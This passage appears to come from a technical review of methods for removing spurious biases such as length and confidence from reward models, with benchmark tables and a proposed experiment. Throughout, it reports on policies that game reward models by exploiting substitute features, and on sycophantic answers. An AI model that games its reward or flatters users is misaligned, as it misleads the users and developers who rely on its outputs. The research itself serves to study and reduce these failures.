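At $\lambda=1$, the new weights satisfy $w_a\cdot C_a=0$, so the score has zero covariance with $z_a$ on the data used to estimate $C_a$. As with PRISM's penalty, large gaps on individual answers are still possible. BiasReducer chooses $\lambda$ separately for each attribute, subject to a limit on lost accuracy.

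For each new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly they vary with the reward and how much each edit changes the scores. It applies either the top edit or a combination of up to four. The table shows mean accuracy across the five reward models.

| Benchmark | Original | Fine-tuned with RRM's method | Fine-tuned on rewritten pairs | BiasReducer, one edit | BiasReducer, several edits |
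|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Hard | 52.5% | 56.7% | 54.5% | 58.7% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 37.0% | 48.5% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 70.5% | 73.0% | 73.9% |

BiasReducer has the best averages, though RRM's method beat it on JudgeBiasBench for two of the five models. BiasReducer uses the benchmark's answers, though not the labels, to select its edits, and it repeats the selection for each of JudgeBiasBench's seven parts. The retrained models lack this advantage. The RRM baseline is an adaptation that fine-tunes finished reward models, whereas the original method trained a reward model from a language model.

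These benchmarks can also reward overcorrection. Arena-StyleConflict consists of 1,000 pairs in which people rejected an answer that was at least 30% longer and had at least as much markdown, so a model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%.

The original models' accuracy on RM-Bench Hard ranges from 44.6% to 60.0%, a spread of 15.3 points. No method in the table raised any model's accuracy on this benchmark by more than 13.0 points. Differences in final scores between papers may therefore reflect the original models more than the methods.

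Liu and colleagues also used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, each on the original and edited versions of one reward model. Qwen3-4B's average answer grew from 274 words to 331 with the original reward and to 285 with the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of its answers 4.29 out of 10 with the original reward and 4.53 with the edited one. With Llama-3.2-3B, the edited reward led to shorter answers of almost the same quality. Sycophancy fell in both cases. Liu and colleagues did not train policies on the two fine-tuned alternatives, so the experiment can't show whether editing produces better policies than augmentation.

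### How removing one bias can strengthen another

A policy that can no longer earn reward through length may learn to earn it in other ways. *Reward Bias Substitution*, by Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, argues that correcting one bias can redirect optimisation towards another, and that ordinary benchmarks cannot detect this.

For example, suppose a reward model gives a bonus of 1 for each unit of length and 0.6 for each unit of confidence. Suppose also that both features have a normal distribution with variance 1 in the reference model's answers, with correlation $\rho$, and that neither is related to quality. With $\beta=1$, the best policy raises average confidence by

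$$0.6+\rho.$$

Removing the length bonus changes this to 0.6.

| Correlation between length and confidence | Rise in confidence with the length bonus | Rise without it |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

The correlation between length and confidence could be negative because hedging adds words. The length bonus then holds confidence down, and removing that bonus makes the policy more confident, even though the bonus for confidence hasn't changed. If the correlation is positive, the same correction makes the policy less confident. The outcome depends on the reference model, which a benchmark of fixed answers doesn't include.

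The paper sorts the possible outcomes by what happens to the true quality of the policy's answers and to its other spurious features.

| True quality | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

One theorem is that the same correction to the same reward model can lead to success, success with a side effect, substitution or overcorrection, depending on the reference model. The proof uses four reference models, one for each outcome. Every benchmark measurement is identical in the four cases, even if it includes the true quality of each answer. A second theorem is that measurements on the policies' own answers, before and after the correction, are enough to distinguish these outcomes. This follows almost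 directly from the definitions, and it requires a reliable measure of quality and a complete list of spurious features. In practice, a developer can rule out substitution only among the features on the list.

Lamparth and colleagues tested a length penalty by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using a Skywork reward model and four seeds per setting. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The penalty shortened answers and lowered accuracy on TriviaQA. The policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, but it distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones less well, with the area under the ROC curve falling from 0.72 to 0.65 (0.5 is chance). Multiple-choice accuracy and sycophancy showed no clear change.

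Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the shift. However, the researchers set its size by hand instead of matching it to a measured length bonus. In the example above, with a correlation of −0.5, replacing the length bonus of 1 with a penalty of 1 would raise confidence by 1.1, while removing the bonus would raise it by 0.6. An exactly length-invariant reward might therefore cause a smaller shift than the one in the experiment.

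**Two published corrections.** The researchers also retested existing methods on five reward models with best-of-N selection. One method subtracts the length trend from the scores, like the correction compared with CIRM earlier. With all AlpacaEval prompts pooled, it cut the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the four strongest reward models all favoured shorter answers after the correction. For three of them, the correlation was stronger than before. On the mathematics problems of GSM8K, all five models favoured longer answers after the correction, and accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one. The edit by Fein and colleagues improved best-of-N results for four of the five reward models.

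The paper also surveys 30 works on correcting biases. In five of them, policy quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of those five it fell only in the new tests. Twelve others reported better policies but did not track enough other features to rule out substitution, and the remaining thirteen did not measure how policy quality changed. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, with two or more reference models.

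Links between other features can be easy to overlook. In 14,375 responses to Reddit users whom others had judged to be at fault, those that endorsed the user were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for model and prompt. Rewarding brevity could therefore also encourage flattery, although the GRPO experiment found no clear sign of this.

### What invariance leaves unrestricted

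Let $g$ be a transformation that changes an answer's length and $h$ one that changes its confidence. A reward model with $r(gy)=r(y)$ for every answer $y$ is invariant to $g$, but its reward can still change by any amount, $r(hy)-r(y)$, under $h$. If the model is invariant to both, it is also invariant to their combinations, because $r(ghy)=r(hy)=r(y)$. This does not limit how much the reward can change under a transformation outside the group that $g$ and $h$ generate, such as adding headings.

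*Reward Bias Substitution* tests a penalty, a calibration and an edit, but not augmentation or exact invariance. A small example suggests how these two might differ. Suppose people choose the longer answer 57% of the time, whether or not it has headings, and that exactly one answer in each pair has headings. In 80% of pairs, it is the longer one. Consider a weak reward model that adds one bonus for length and one for headings:

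| Method | Length bonus | Headings bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.28 | 0 |
| Adding copies with only the lengths reversed | 0 | 0.17 |
| Training a model that can't use length | 0 | 0.17 |
| Averaging the ordinary model's scores over length | 0 | 0 |

The answer with headings wins $0.8\times0.57+0.2\times0.43=54.2\%$ of the time, so when length is unavailable, the model learns to use headings as a substitute. Augmentation and an invariant architecture have the same effect here because both refit the model after removing length. Averaging the finished model's scores avoids this substitution because ordinary training has already separated the effects of length and headings.

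A rewriter's side effects can also leave part of the original bias in place and create a new one. If lengthening an answer also added headings and shortening removed them, the longer answer in every copy would have the headings. Training on the original pairs and these copies would then give a length bonus of about 0.13 and a heading penalty of about 0.16.

For neural networks, the two approaches should differ mainly on unusual answers. An augmented model may still score some of these differently based on length, and the policy can find and exploit that difference. An exactly invariant model removes this option, so the policy has to increase its reward in other ways. These can also be undesirable. Demir and colleagues found that training with an exactly invariant reward led to unrequested comments about race and gender.

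### A direct test

None of the studies discussed here compares augmentation with exact invariance on the same reward model and preference data. BiasReducer's comparison comes closest, but its edit doesn't guarantee equal scores.

A direct test needs a transformation that a program can perform without error and that a policy can exploit. The prefix "Sure, here is the response:", which earlier experiments planted in training data, would be suitable. The researchers could add it to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones, then score every answer both with and without it. Let $r^+_i$ and $r^-_j$ be the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, where $i$ and $j$ are 1 with the prefix and 0 without. The two training losses would be

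$$\underbrace{\frac14\sum_{i,j}\ell\big(r^+_i-r^-_j\big)}_{\text{augmentation}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\ell\Big(\tfrac12\sum_i r^+_i-\tfrac12\sum_j r^-_j\Big)}_{\text{exact invariance}}.$$

Counterfactual data augmentation and architectural invariance both need four scoring passes per pair, so it is easy to compare them using equal data and computation. An ordinary reward model needs only two passes, so it could go through the data twice as often with the same computation. Averaging its scores after training would give a fourth system without any extra training. All four systems should start from the same language model and be given the same amount of tuning and several random seeds.

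The researchers would then measure:

- the typical and largest invariance gaps, on held-out answers and on answers from the trained policies;
- accuracy on pairs where the prefix no longer predicts the label;
- how often the policies use the prefix, and how their length, confidence and sycophancy change;
- the quality of the policies' answers, judged by people or by checkable solutions.

Researchers should repeat the policy measurements as optimisation gets stronger, for example with best-of-N from 4 to 256 and at several checkpoints of one reinforcement learning run. Averaging takes two passes to score an answer, so a fair test of best-of-N would also let the augmented model choose from twice as many candidates. The averaging program must handle repeated prefixes, because a policy might learn to write the prefix twice.

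If the augmented model's gap stayed small on the policies' answers, exact invariance would add little benefit for its extra scoring passes. If the gap grew with optimisation and the prefix appeared more often, the exact method would be preferable. If confidence or length rose equally under both methods, the developer would need to correct more than one attribute.
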